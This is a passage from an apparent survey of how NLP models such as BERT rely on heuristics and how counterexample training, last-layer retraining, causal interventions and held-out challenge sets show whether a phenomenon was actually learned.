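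These figures are invented, and ordinary training does not directly minimise description length. But *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) develops a similar account for neural networks and uses the same block-by-block method to estimate the fixed number of bits needed to describe each predictor.

### Relative ease and the number needed

Lovering and colleagues first repeated the number experiment, but this time they replaced 0% to 50% of the training data with heuristic-only examples and added no intended-only ones. The table gives the description lengths in thousands of bits.

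| Intended feature | MDL of the heuristic | MDL of the intended feature |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Begins with a duplicate | 0.42 | 175.74 |
| Has two equal numbers side by side | 0.37 | 242.20 |
| First number equals last | 0.37 | 397.64 |

The network learned the first rule without error when only 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples. It kept making errors on the last rule even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

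We should treat the exact values for the harder features with caution. Sending 200,000 labels without a classifier would take 200,000 bits, yet the labels for two of the features took more than that because the classifiers overfitted the small early blocks. The earlier study by Jha and colleagues also ranked the last two features in the opposite order. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several other measures of ease that researchers have used, including how few parameters a model needs to learn the feature and how well a linear classifier can detect it before training.

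The experiments on language used 20 pairs of features. The model had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the initial 2,000 training examples were ambiguous. In one pair, every grammatical training sentence had a singular noun just before the verb, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman." A counterexample kept the singular noun but made the verb disagree with its subject, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman." The counterexample rates were again 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. For each pair, Lovering and colleagues recorded the lowest rate at which the model's F-score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.99 on the test set.

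The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the heuristic, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the lowest rate of counterexamples that was enough was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. When the intended feature was much easier to extract than the heuristic, the models learned it without any counterexamples.

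Much of this seems to be due to how easy the heuristic is to extract. For BERT, the correlation was −0.71 using only the heuristic's MDL and 0.44 using only the intended feature's. The choice of tasks may explain the difference, because BERT's MDL ranged from 12 to 3,421 bits for the heuristics but only from 93 to 443 for the intended features. The experiment therefore tests the effect of varying the heuristic better than the effect of varying the intended feature.

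The two things being compared also overlap somewhat. Lovering and colleagues computed MDL by training all of the model's weights, so a low value means that the model learns the feature quickly when nothing competes with it, but doesn't show that the feature was there before this training. The correlation is between fast learning in isolation and fast learning in competition, and they noted that they had not shown the relationship to be causal.

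BERT and T5 could learn every intended feature when tested on it alone, so an easier feature had evidently kept them from using the intended one. Lovering and colleagues warned that fine-tuning may not lead a model to use a feature that is too hard to extract after pretraining.

### More pretraining, fewer counterexamples

The 20 pairs compared different features in the same pretrained models. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead kept the features fixed and varied the amount of pretraining data. They pretrained twelve RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words each and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimated was pretrained on 30 billion words.

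Warstadt and colleagues' dataset pairs four linguistic features with five surface features, giving 20 tasks. In one task, every training sentence labeled 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while sentences labeled 0 have neither. The model could learn either rule. They then replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with counterexamples to the surface rule. Some counterexamples had only the surface feature, and others had only the linguistic one. They called this inoculation, though it is augmentation in the sense used here.

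Warstadt and colleagues tested the models on counterexamples from different templates, and first checked that each model could learn each feature from unambiguous data. Most models did so almost perfectly, but those pretrained on less than 100 million words learned two syntactic features poorly. They left out the runs that failed this check.

The table shows where the models moved from mostly following the surface rule to mostly following the linguistic one.

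| Pretraining words | Counterexamples per 10,000 at the change |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Change incomplete at 100 |
| 10 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Already partly changed at 0 |

These results summarize all 20 tasks, which differed considerably. Even without counterexamples, most models preferred the linguistic rule to one based on sentence length, but they strongly preferred a rule based on title-style capitals to the linguistic rule. On the task that paired capitals with irregular past-tense verbs, the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 counterexamples to follow the linguistic rule reliably, while RoBERTa-base needed 10.

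The models differed in more than the amount of training text. Warstadt and colleagues chose the network size separately for each amount, and RoBERTa-base's training data also included news and web text that the others' did not. The broad trend is convincing, but these other differences may partly explain the last row of the table.

The models learned to represent the linguistic features long before they began to prefer them. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) likewise found, using description length, that syntactic features become easy to extract after relatively little pretraining. This is compatible with the results on relative extractability, because a model can have a usable representation of verb forms while the presence of the word "the" is still easier to extract.

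### What the speed of adaptation shows

Fast adaptation supports the Missed Connection Hypothesis, that the model already has the relevant feature but has not applied it. RoBERTa-base's result on irregular verbs is an example. The test verbs differed from the training verbs, so the model could not have learned which test verbs were irregular from the training sentences alone. That knowledge must have come from pretraining, and the model learned from the ten counterexamples only that it mattered for the task.

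Fast adaptation does not always mean that the model already knew the feature. The recurrent network in the number experiments had no pretraining, and it still learned to look for a 1 when there were only ten heuristic-only examples. That feature was easy enough to learn during the same training run. To use speed as evidence of earlier knowledge, we need either a feature the model could not have learned from the examples it was given or a comparison with an untrained copy of the same model.

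Slow adaptation is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the model has to learn a new feature or that the heuristic is very easy. For example, the RoBERTa models pretrained on 1 million words passed the check on several linguistic features, yet 100 counterexamples were not enough to make them reliably prefer those features. A researcher who saw only the slow adaptation might wrongly conclude that the models could not represent the features. Training the same model on unambiguous data, as Warstadt and colleagues did, helps to avoid this mistake.

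### Retraining only the last layer

A more direct way to look for existing features is to prevent the model from learning new ones. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained classifiers in the ordinary way and then froze everything except the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features the rest of the network extracts. They replaced that layer with a new one trained on a small set in which the misleading feature no longer predicted the label. For Waterbirds, this set had equal numbers of each kind of bird on each background.

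The table gives percent accuracy on the group of test examples where the model did worst. Group DRO trains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with high error.

| Dataset | Misleading feature | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MNLI | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
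| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mentions of groups, such as a religion | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

On the image datasets, the networks had clearly extracted the right features but given them too little weight. BERT's improvement on MNLI was less complete, since the new last layer gained 8.8 points, about three-quarters of the 11.8-point gap between ordinary training and Group DRO. Some of the remaining gap may come from features that BERT could supply only if its earlier layers changed, but the two methods also used different data and training procedures. The heuristic here concerned negation words, so we can't infer from this result whether BERT's last layer had access to the word-order information needed for HANS.

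Kirichenko and colleagues also used images made of two halves to test networks that had not been pretrained. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was easy to recognise, and the bottom half showed a harder object that determined the label. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a network given a new last layer could recognise the harder object almost as well as one trained on that object alone.

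When the two halves of the training images matched perfectly, the ordinary networks scored 0% on images whose halves disagreed. With a new last layer, the networks still did well if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less well if it showed a photograph of a car or truck. So a network can score 0% while still extracting the right feature, but a perfect and much easier cue can stop it from learning that feature properly.

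Sometimes changing the last layer is not enough. One image classifier usually classified objects by texture, using shape in 21.4% of cases where the two conflicted. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

Last-layer retraining is most informative when it succeeds, because the improvement must come from features the model already had. If it fails but ordinary fine-tuning works, the model may have learned something new, or it may have converted information from an earlier layer into a form the last layer can use.

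### Choosing the examples

In the experiments described so far, researchers drew counterexamples at random or generated them from templates. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, asked whether choosing examples more carefully would reduce the number needed. They used ELECTRA-small, a small question-answering model trained on SQuAD. Their challenge set was a version of Adversarial SQuAD with 1,787 examples, and they identified 728 of these as containing a distracting sentence.

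Chen and Tanrikulu built their method on dataset cartography, which Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020 to sort training examples by how a model's predictions on them change during training. They trained the model on the challenge set for five epochs, recorded its F1 score on each example after every epoch, and classed the examples whose scores varied most as ambiguous. They then fine-tuned the original model for one epoch on the most ambiguous examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on random examples and on random examples with distractors, using between 100 and 700 examples for each method.

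The table gives F1 scores for the best model from each method. In the shuffled challenge set, the sentences of each paragraph are in random order, so the distractor is no longer always at the end. TriviaQA is a separate set of trivia questions.

| Fine-tuning examples | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Shuffled version | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 random | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
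| 700 with distractors | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| 500 most ambiguous | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

The ambiguous examples closed about 81% of the original performance gap, compared with 67% for the random ones, with 200 fewer examples. But they lowered scores more than the random ones did, by 2.7 points rather than 2.1 on SQuAD and by 2.9 rather than 1.8 on TriviaQA. Chen and Tanrikulu describe their method as less damaging to the original task than both alternatives, but that is true only of the comparison with distractors.

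The gains on the challenge set are also uncertain, because Chen and Tanrikulu do not describe a separate test portion. If they tested on all 1,787 examples, the fine-tuning data for the model with ambiguous examples included 28% of the test set, and the data for the other two models included 39%. The shuffled version would have the same problem, because it contains the same questions and answers.

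The figure of 500 also leaves out the examples used to select them. Chen and Tanrikulu needed correct answers for the whole challenge set, and five epochs of training on it, to find the ambiguous examples. The method may still be useful when someone already has a large challenge set and wants a better model. For diagnosis, its result is not directly comparable with the original inoculation curves, which used random examples.

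## Whether success shows the phenomenon was learned

Chen and Tanrikulu may have tested their models partly on the training examples. Testing on a separate portion of the challenge set prevents this, but the two portions usually still share templates, vocabulary and accidental cues, because the same program or the same writers produced both. A model can then close the performance gap by learning these shared features instead of the phenomenon. For example, three rules solve most of the numerical reasoning set, and the distractor always comes last in Adversarial SQuAD.

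When the gap closes and the original score holds, Liu and colleagues diagnose a data gap. That follows only if the model has learned the phenomenon. If it has learned a template instead, it may still be unable to learn the phenomenon, in which case the diagnosis is wrong and the problem is a limitation of the model.

Later work still relies on such splits. *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding* (2025) describes a small model that scored 89.8% on SNLI and 74.9% on 14,363 SNLI-based pairs that a program had altered to change the label. One-fifth of the altered pairs were used for fine-tuning and the rest for testing. Even a perfect score on that test would not show whether the model could handle a change that the program never makes.

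### Templates that vary one thing at a time

In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) extended inoculation by making the training and test examples differ in one known respect. They studied dative alternation, which is the choice between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him", and numerical reasoning. Their numerical reasoning pairs use bare numbers, "more than" and "less than". For example, a premise that there are 3 apples on a table entails that there are more than 2.

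They built the examples in four steps:

1. Choose premises from the MNLI training set that contain the phenomenon.
2. Replace at least four phrases in each premise with slots, keeping the words that matter for the phenomenon.
3. Have crowdworkers write six fillers for each slot, at most one word longer or shorter than the original phrase, and combine the fillers in every possible way.
4. Generate hypotheses that differ from the premise only in the phenomenon, so that the label follows from the change.

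One dative premise is "The allies across the sea have promised to lend Italy some of their land." It entails both that they have promised to lend some of their land to Italy and that they have promised to lend some of their land. The contradictory hypothesis, which omits the land, is that they have promised to lend Italy. There are no neutral dative pairs. The 28 dative templates produced about 91,000 pairs, and the 30 numerical templates produced about 602,000.

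Rozen and colleagues then divided the data by syntactic complexity, main verb and number range. Simple templates have fewer than 16 words, with the dative verb or the number near the top of the parse tree. Complex ones have more than 25 words, with the verb or number deeper in the tree.

The model was BERT-base trained on MNLI. The table gives its accuracy in percent before any further training.

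| Test set | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| Dative alternation | 99.9 | – | 2.3 | 50.8 |
| Numerical reasoning | 50.3 | 1.7 | 55.3 | 39.8 |

Rozen and colleagues then tried ordinary inoculation, in which the training and test pairs had the same mix of complexity levels and number values but did not share templates. They averaged the results over five splits. With up to 4,000 dative examples, accuracy on the contradictions rose from near 0 to about 90%, and accuracy on MNLI fell by about 2 points. BERT needed more examples for numerical reasoning, which it seemed to have learned after 10,000 and did almost perfectly after 100,000. Its MNLI accuracy fell by up to 6.5 points.

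Rozen and colleagues interpret both results as evidence of gaps in MNLI. The 6.5-point loss makes that interpretation less certain for the second result, because Liu and colleagues treated worse performance on the original task as a separate outcome.

### New verbs and longer sentences

Rozen and colleagues trained BERT on one set of dative sentences and tested it on sentences from the same templates with different fillers. The test sentences either kept the main verb or replaced it with one that BERT had not seen in the dative training examples. Accuracy was similar in both cases, so BERT had learned more than a list of verbs, although the difference was somewhat larger for complex sentences.

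Changing sentence complexity between training and testing had a larger effect. BERT did well on simple sentences whether it had trained on simple or complex ones, but it did worse on complex sentences after training on simple ones than after training on complex ones. Rozen and colleagues concluded that BERT had not learned the alternation separately from the positions of the verb's arguments, and that the training examples needed to include complex sentences.

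A shortcut could produce the same pattern. In the example about Italy, the contradictory hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and neither entailed hypothesis is. A model could label all three correctly by reversing the subsequence heuristic and answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis is such a run. This rule would work for any verb, but it would fail when the sentence continues after the object, because dropping the object would leave a break. Rozen and colleagues did not test a baseline of this kind, so we can't tell whether BERT used this rule. It would explain the good transfer to new verbs and the weaker transfer to complex sentences.

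### Numbers outside the training range

Numerical reasoning showed the opposite pattern. Moving between simple and complex sentences lowered scores by at most 3.2 points after 3,000 examples. Rozen and colleagues suggested that BERT only needed to find a local phrase such as "more than 7", wherever it appeared in the sentence.

They then trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on the same range, on 60 to 79 and on 200 to 299. The templates stayed the same, but the other fillers changed. BERT did much better on the range it had trained on. On the other two ranges, accuracy was still below 70% after 20,000 examples and seemed to have stopped rising. Results for numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 were much like those for 200 to 299.

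An accuracy just under 70% is also less impressive than it sounds. The label depends on the phrases in the two sentences and on which number is larger. Suppose that a model has learned the phrases but never compares the numbers. It answers "contradiction" when both sentences give a bare number, "entailment" whenever the phrases allow it, and "neutral" otherwise. Rozen and colleagues' program produces 4 kinds of entailed hypothesis, 6 neutral and 12 contradictory. The model would get all 4 of the entailed kinds right, 4 of the neutral and at least 2 of the contradictory. If the three labels are equally common, its accuracy is:

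(4/4 + 4/6 + 2/12) / 3 ≈ 61%

So BERT may have transferred the meaning of "more than" and "less than" to the new ranges, but very little of the ability to compare numbers.

Rozen and colleagues concluded that BERT had an inherent weakness, which contradicts the conclusion drawn from ordinary inoculation. They suggested that BERT had mostly memorised which number was larger in each pair. This is plausible for the narrow range, because there are only 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs of different numbers between 30 and 49. If the program drew them evenly, BERT would see each pair about 50 times in 20,000 examples.

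Memorising the pairs is a poor explanation of the ordinary run, where the numbers went from 2 to 999. That range has almost a million ordered pairs, and 100,000 examples can cover at most about a tenth of them. Unless the program picked certain numbers far more often than others, BERT must have learned something that applied to pairs it had not seen. It may have learned roughly where each number falls in the order, since even 10,000 examples would include each number about 20 times. That would be enough for new pairs of familiar numbers but would not help with unfamiliar numbers.

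The range experiment therefore removes the support for the first verdict but does not establish the opposite one. It shows that BERT does not learn a general rule for comparing numbers from twenty neighbouring examples. Those examples have their own data gap, because they never show that 6 is less than 7 as a first digit, or how to compare three-digit numbers. Before claiming an inherent weakness, we would want to see BERT fail after training on a wide range. A useful experiment would train it on most numbers from 2 to 999, then test it on the numbers left out of that range and on larger ones. Rozen and colleagues' ordinary run does not test this, because it separated the templates but not the numbers.

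### Negation with new words

Geiger and colleagues ran a stricter test in their 2020 experiment on how "not" reverses an inference. Their dataset, Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), has 2,678 pairs made by replacing one noun in an SNLI sentence with a more general or more specific one. The noun falls under "not" in 1,202 of the pairs and under no negation in the other 1,476.

BERT trained on SNLI scored 94.4% on the pairs without such a negation and 2.2% on the pairs with it. It evidently distinguished more general nouns from more specific ones but ignored the "not". SNLI has only 38 pairs with negation in both sentences, but adding MNLI, which has about 18,000, hardly changed the results. Many of those pairs may not show how negation affects a change from a general word to a specific one, so their number alone is weak evidence that MNLI covers the phenomenon.

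Geiger and colleagues then split the negated pairs so that no noun replaced in training was also replaced in the test. The 1,002 training pairs were about people, instruments, food and other things, while the 200 test pairs were mostly about dogs and buildings. Memorising that "not holding plants" entails "not holding flowers" would not help a model with a sentence about dogs. BERT therefore scored 90.0% after inoculation on nouns that the added examples had not covered.

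A pretrained BERT reached 96.7% after training on the negated pairs without any training on SNLI, while a BERT with no pretraining reached 62.3%. The pretrained model therefore seems to have learned the relations between nouns in pretraining, and how negation affects them from the added examples. Guessing gives 50%, so Geiger and colleagues took the 62.3% as a sign that the dataset also contains some accidental cues.

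However, the task is easier than the word split suggests. Every training and test pair contained "not", and BERT had been wrong so consistently that reversing all its answers would have given 97.8%. It could have improved by learning to reverse its answer whenever two sentences differ by one noun, without checking for negation. CBOW, the baseline that ignores word order, scored 95.5% after the same training, so a model could succeed without understanding which words a negation applies to. BERT kept its SNLI accuracy, so it did not start reversing its answers everywhere, but few SNLI pairs differ by a single noun, so this does not rule out the narrower shortcut. Testing BERT on the non-negated MoNLI pairs after training would have been more informative.

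### Swapping internal states

Geiger and colleagues agreed that correct answers were weak evidence about what BERT had learned, so they also looked inside the model. They compared BERT with a short algorithm that would solve MoNLI by finding the relation between the two nouns, then reversing it if the sentence contains "not".

They began with probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a model's internal vectors. The probes could recover the relation between the nouns at almost all of the 36 places they tried. But information can be present in a network without affecting its answers. To test whether BERT used it, they ran what they call interchange interventions:

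1. Run BERT on pair A.
2. Run BERT on pair B and save the internal vector at one chosen place.
3. Run BERT on pair A again, with the saved vector in place of its own.
4. Compare BERT's new answer for A with the answer the algorithm would give if it used B's noun relation.

If that place holds the noun relation, the result should follow a simple pattern:

Relation in A = relation in B: the answer for A stays the same

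Relation in A ≠ relation in B: the answer for A flips

Geiger and colleagues swapped the third layer's vector for the replaced noun in the hypothesis between every ordered pair of MoNLI examples, about 7 million swaps in all. They then searched for groups of examples in which every swap gave the predicted result. The largest had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. They calculated that if swaps changed the answers at random, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would be less than one hundred-millionth.

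That comparison is probably too generous, since it treats the swaps as independent. Sentences with similar nouns have similar vectors, so their swaps are likely to succeed or fail together. The 98 examples involved only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in the dataset. The four groups together cover about 9% of MoNLI. This supports Geiger and colleagues' claim that BERT "partially embeds" the algorithm, but is far from showing that BERT uses it in general. The true extent could be larger, because they tested every pair at only one place and their search was not guaranteed to find the largest groups.

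Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, returned to the question with a better search method. They learned a rotation of the vector space and swapped only some of the rotated dimensions, rather than whole vectors. Their version of BERT, trained on MNLI and then MoNLI, solved the task perfectly. In its ninth layer, they found 256 dimensions for the noun relation and another 256 for negation, and every swap they evaluated gave the result the algorithm predicted.

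The representation that had seemed to store the noun relation actually recorded the two nouns separately. When divided further, it split almost perfectly into one part that identified the premise noun and another that identified the hypothesis noun, with 97% to 98% of swaps giving the predicted result. The swaps cannot show whether later layers compare the words in a general way or rely on associations between particular words. By contrast, a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of symbols were both equal or both unequal seems to have stored the relation itself, because its representation of equality could not be broken down into the individual symbols.

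The search method also limits the conclusion. Geiger, Wu and colleagues searched a frozen network with random weights, which scored 50% on the equality task. They could not find a match when the network was small, but when its hidden layer was far larger than its input, the search began to find structure that made the swaps work. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complex.

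A rotation is a much more restricted mapping, so this proof does not overturn the MoNLI result. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers know of no pretrained large language model that stores such a variable in a non-linear form, though it describes disagreement about whether to require linear mappings. Swaps therefore add to the evidence from held-out words, but they need their own controls.

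### When a second negation appears

A later challenge set, *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), shows how far training on MoNLI generalises. It expands each of the 1,202 negated MoNLI pairs into six versions with up to two negations, each applying either to the replaced noun or to something else. "The cowboy did not fall off a horse" entails that he did not fall off a racehorse. But "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse" means that he did fall off one, because the second negation cancels the first.

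The model was DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT that had already been trained on three NLI datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50%.

| Negations in the sentence | Before | After MoNLI | After MoNLI and ScoNe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| One, applying elsewhere | 86.0 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| Two, both applying elsewhere | 81.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
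| One, applying to the noun | 5.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| One applying to the noun, one elsewhere | 5.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Two, both applying to the noun | 91.0 | 8.9 | 100.0 |

DeBERTa initially ignored negation, which happens to give the right label when two negations cancel. Training on MoNLI taught it to reverse the label when a negation applied to the noun. It also learned to tell such negations from those elsewhere in the sentence, so it had not just learned to react to the word "not". But when there were two negations, it reversed the label only once. RoBERTa showed the same pattern, falling from 96.5% to 4.5% on the last row.

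A researcher who tested only on MoNLI would have seen a score of 100% and might have concluded that DeBERTa had learned how negation works. The second set shows that it had learned a narrower rule that fit all its training data. Adding ScoNe examples to the training removed the failure, so it was not a fixed limit of the model. The final test used new nouns in the same sentence patterns as the training data, so the perfect scores don't show how the model would handle a third negation or a different negative construction.

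### Controls for a convincing success

The easiest control to add is a test on templates the model did not see in training. The HANS experiment with withheld subcases did this, and so does *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026), which describes a model that turns the output of software verification tools into plain explanations. Each of twelve kinds of output had four templates. When the model trained on three and was tested on the fourth, its soundness score was 82.4%, compared with 90.0% when training and test shared templates. The 7.6-point difference estimates how much of the original score depended on familiar wording. New templates alone are not enough, however. BERT passed a test with new templates on numbers from 2 to 999, and the problem appeared only when the number range changed.

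For that reason, the test should also hold out values along a named dimension that the intended rule ignores, such as the verb, the noun or the size of the numbers. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) did this with people's names. Its models trained on text mixed with sequences from an artificial task, and the tests used either the same names or new ones. Accuracy on familiar names was 100% whether the task made up 5% or 30% of the training mixture, but accuracy on new names fell from 90.3% at 5% to 75.7% at 30%. More training examples made the transfer worse, which a test on familiar names alone would not have shown.

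A harder test leaves an entire task out of training. *MatheMagic* (2025) reports training Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on eight kinds of altered arithmetic and testing it on a ninth. The model succeeded on the new kind only when the rule was very simple. It may still have learned the other eight, since a model can learn one rule without acquiring a general ability to infer rules. How much variation to hold out depends on the claim a researcher wants to make.

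A second challenge set checks for cues that the first one shares with the training data without its designers realising. Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, combined this control with held-out verbs. They trained models on template sentences covering eight English constructions, including the resultative, as in "She hammered the metal flat", where the hammering makes the metal flat. They then tested the models on two existing sets written by hand for an earlier study. The harder set includes sentences with the same form but a different meaning, such as one about an emperor who buried scholars alive, where the burying did not make them alive.

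| Model | First outside set, before | After | Harder outside set, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 66 | 33 | 39 |
| Mistral-8B | 49 | 63 | 36 | 37 |

Guessing gives 33% on the harder set. Mackintosh and colleagues concluded that the models relied on surface cues and that better training methods or architectures would be needed. The reliance on surface cues is well supported, but the need for better methods or architectures doesn't follow from the experiment, because the training data apparently lacked the contrast between sentences of the same form. Adding pairs with this contrast would show whether the models could learn it. Some of the gain on the first set may also come from practice with NLI questions in general. Training on ordinary NLI pairs could have measured this effect.

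Whether a model appears to have learned the phenomenon can depend on the choice of the second set. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned two families of language models on up to 128 pairs from MNLI or SNLI and tracked their accuracy on seven other NLI datasets, including HANS and PAWS. One model trained on SNLI scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gave 50%. After allowing for accuracy on the original task, they found no consistent relationship between success on one outside set and success on another. Accuracy on the same two sets could rise together for one model and move in opposite directions for another. These models had not trained on counterexamples, but the result is a good reason to test on several outside sets.

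A low score on an outside set is also hard to interpret without a comparison. *MERGE* (2025) found that NLI models generalise poorly even when a test changes only a few words and keeps the usual heuristics intact. A low score after inoculation may therefore reflect unfamiliar wording in general rather than a failure to learn the phenomenon. Testing the model on the outside set before and after training, as Mackintosh and colleagues did, helps to distinguish these explanations.

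Finally, a shallow baseline shows how well a model can score without the intended ability. It can be a few hand-written rules, a model that ignores word order, or a network without pretraining. If the baseline is trained, it should use the same examples as the main model. If a baseline does as well as the main model, as CBOW did on MoNLI, the researcher has to change the test before concluding anything about the phenomenon.

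## When failure to adapt shows a model limitation

Sometimes we can prove that a model will keep failing no matter how much we train it. The decomposable attention model (DA) is the clearest case because its answers cannot depend on word order. For most other models, the only evidence of a limitation is failed training runs, and a run can fail for reasons that have little to do with what the model can learn.

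### A limitation that follows from the equations

Take the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" with two hypotheses, the same sentence again and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The premise entails the first but not the second. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, represent each word by a vector that is the same wherever the word stands. Write aᵢ for the vectors of the premise words and bⱼ for those of the hypothesis words. DA then computes a label in three steps, where F, G and H are small neural networks:

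1. Attend. Score each pair of words by F(aᵢ)·F(bⱼ). For each premise word, use the scores as weights to form an average of the hypothesis words, βᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ. Form an average αⱼ of the premise words for each hypothesis word in the same way.
2. Compare. Compute G(aᵢ, βᵢ) for each premise word and G(bⱼ, αⱼ) for each hypothesis word.
3. Aggregate. Add up the results for each sentence, and let H choose a label from the two sums.

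Exchanging "doctor" and "lawyer" in the hypothesis only changes the order of the vectors bⱼ. Each βᵢ is a sum over the same terms, so it doesn't change. The vectors G(bⱼ, αⱼ) are reordered, but their sum doesn't change either. H therefore receives identical inputs for the two hypotheses and returns the same label, which must be wrong for one of them. This happens with any weights in F, G and H, so no training set, learning rate or random seed can prevent the error.

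The proof does not apply to an optional version of DA, also described by Parikh and colleagues, which has a term that depends on the distance between words in a sentence. This term brings in some information about word order. The basic version scored 86.3% on SNLI, matching or beating the earlier models in their comparison, so the benchmark gave little sign of the problem.

### What the proof predicts for HANS

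Even after augmentation with HANS-like examples, DA did badly on the lexical overlap counterexamples, mostly because of the templates. "The senators were helped by the managers" entails "The managers helped the senators" but not "The senators helped the managers", and DA must give both pairs the same label. If the two passive subcases use the same nouns and verbs equally often, DA's accuracies on them should add up to about 100%.

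Of the five non-entailed lexical overlap subcases, four have an entailed counterpart of this kind. The exception is the one with subject and object exchanged. One entailed subcase also has no counterpart, the one with pairs such as "The actors that danced saw the author" and "The actors saw the author". The best possible sum of DA's two averages is therefore:

(4 × 100 + 100 + 100) / 5 = 120

DA scored 94% on the entailed pairs and 26% on the non-entailed ones, which also add up to 120. The bound is approximate, because HANS has further versions of some templates and McCoy and colleagues did not publish DA's scores by subcase for this run. But the match suggests that DA learned about as much from the new examples as a model without access to word order can. DA also scored 100% on the constituent counterexamples, where single words such as "unless" and "probably" can determine the label.

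If the calculation is right, DA scored close to 100% on the pairs with subject and object exchanged. This is consistent with the proof because HANS never pairs a sentence with itself. In the HANS templates, the premise and hypothesis contain exactly the same words only when subject and object are exchanged, so DA could learn to answer "non-entailment" whenever the words match. It would then be wrong about a sentence paired with itself, so a test needs both kinds of pair to expose the limitation. When McCoy and colleagues left the exchanged pairs out of the added training examples, DA scored 1% on them and the other three models scored 100%.

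### Whether the examples contain enough information

We have no such proof for ESIM or BERT, which both use word order. If one of them fails after training on counterexamples, we first need to know whether the examples contained enough information to learn the rule. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) proposed a formal condition for this, called fairness, in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*.

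The condition applies to tasks that a tree of small functions can solve, each taking the outputs of the functions below it as inputs. A training set is fair if, for every function in the tree and every combination of inputs it can receive, there is at least one training example in which the function receives that combination. A simple learner that is given the tree and memorises what each function returns will then solve the task. If a combination is missing, the data do not determine what the function should return for it, so we can learn little about the model from a wrong answer.

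Their small example uses sentences of the form "if A then B", written A ⇒ B, which are false only when A is true and B is false. T and F stand for true and false. The symbol ¬ reverses the value after it, and ε leaves the value unchanged.

| Set | Sentence | Value of the right side | Value of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | T ⇒ εF | F | F |
| Training | T ⇒ ¬F | T | T |
| Training | F ⇒ ¬T | F | T |
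| Training | F ⇒ εT | T | T |
| Test | T ⇒ ¬T | F | F |
| Test | T ⇒ εT | T | T |
| Test | F ⇒ ¬F | T | T |
| Test | F ⇒ εF | F | T |

The four training sentences show ¬ and ε with both values, and ⇒ with all four combinations of left and right values. To solve the test sentence T ⇒ ¬T, a learner can look up ¬T in the third training sentence, which gives F, and then T ⇒ F in the first, which also gives F. It can solve the other three test sentences the same way, although it has seen none of them.

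This works only if the training data include the value of the right side. A learner that saw only the last column could adopt the rule that a sentence is false when it has T on the left and ε on the right. That rule fits all four training sentences but gets two of the four test sentences wrong. Whether the training data are fair therefore depends on what the learner knows about the structure of the problem as well as on the examples. A learner that fails on fair data may lack that knowledge.

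### Results on a fair NLI task

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues built a much larger task on the same principle. Its sentences combine the quantifiers "every", "not every", "some" and "no" with negation, adjectives and adverbs. For example, "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails "no tall kid does not kick some large rock". None of the models were pretrained, and pretraining could not have helped because the words are arbitrary tokens.

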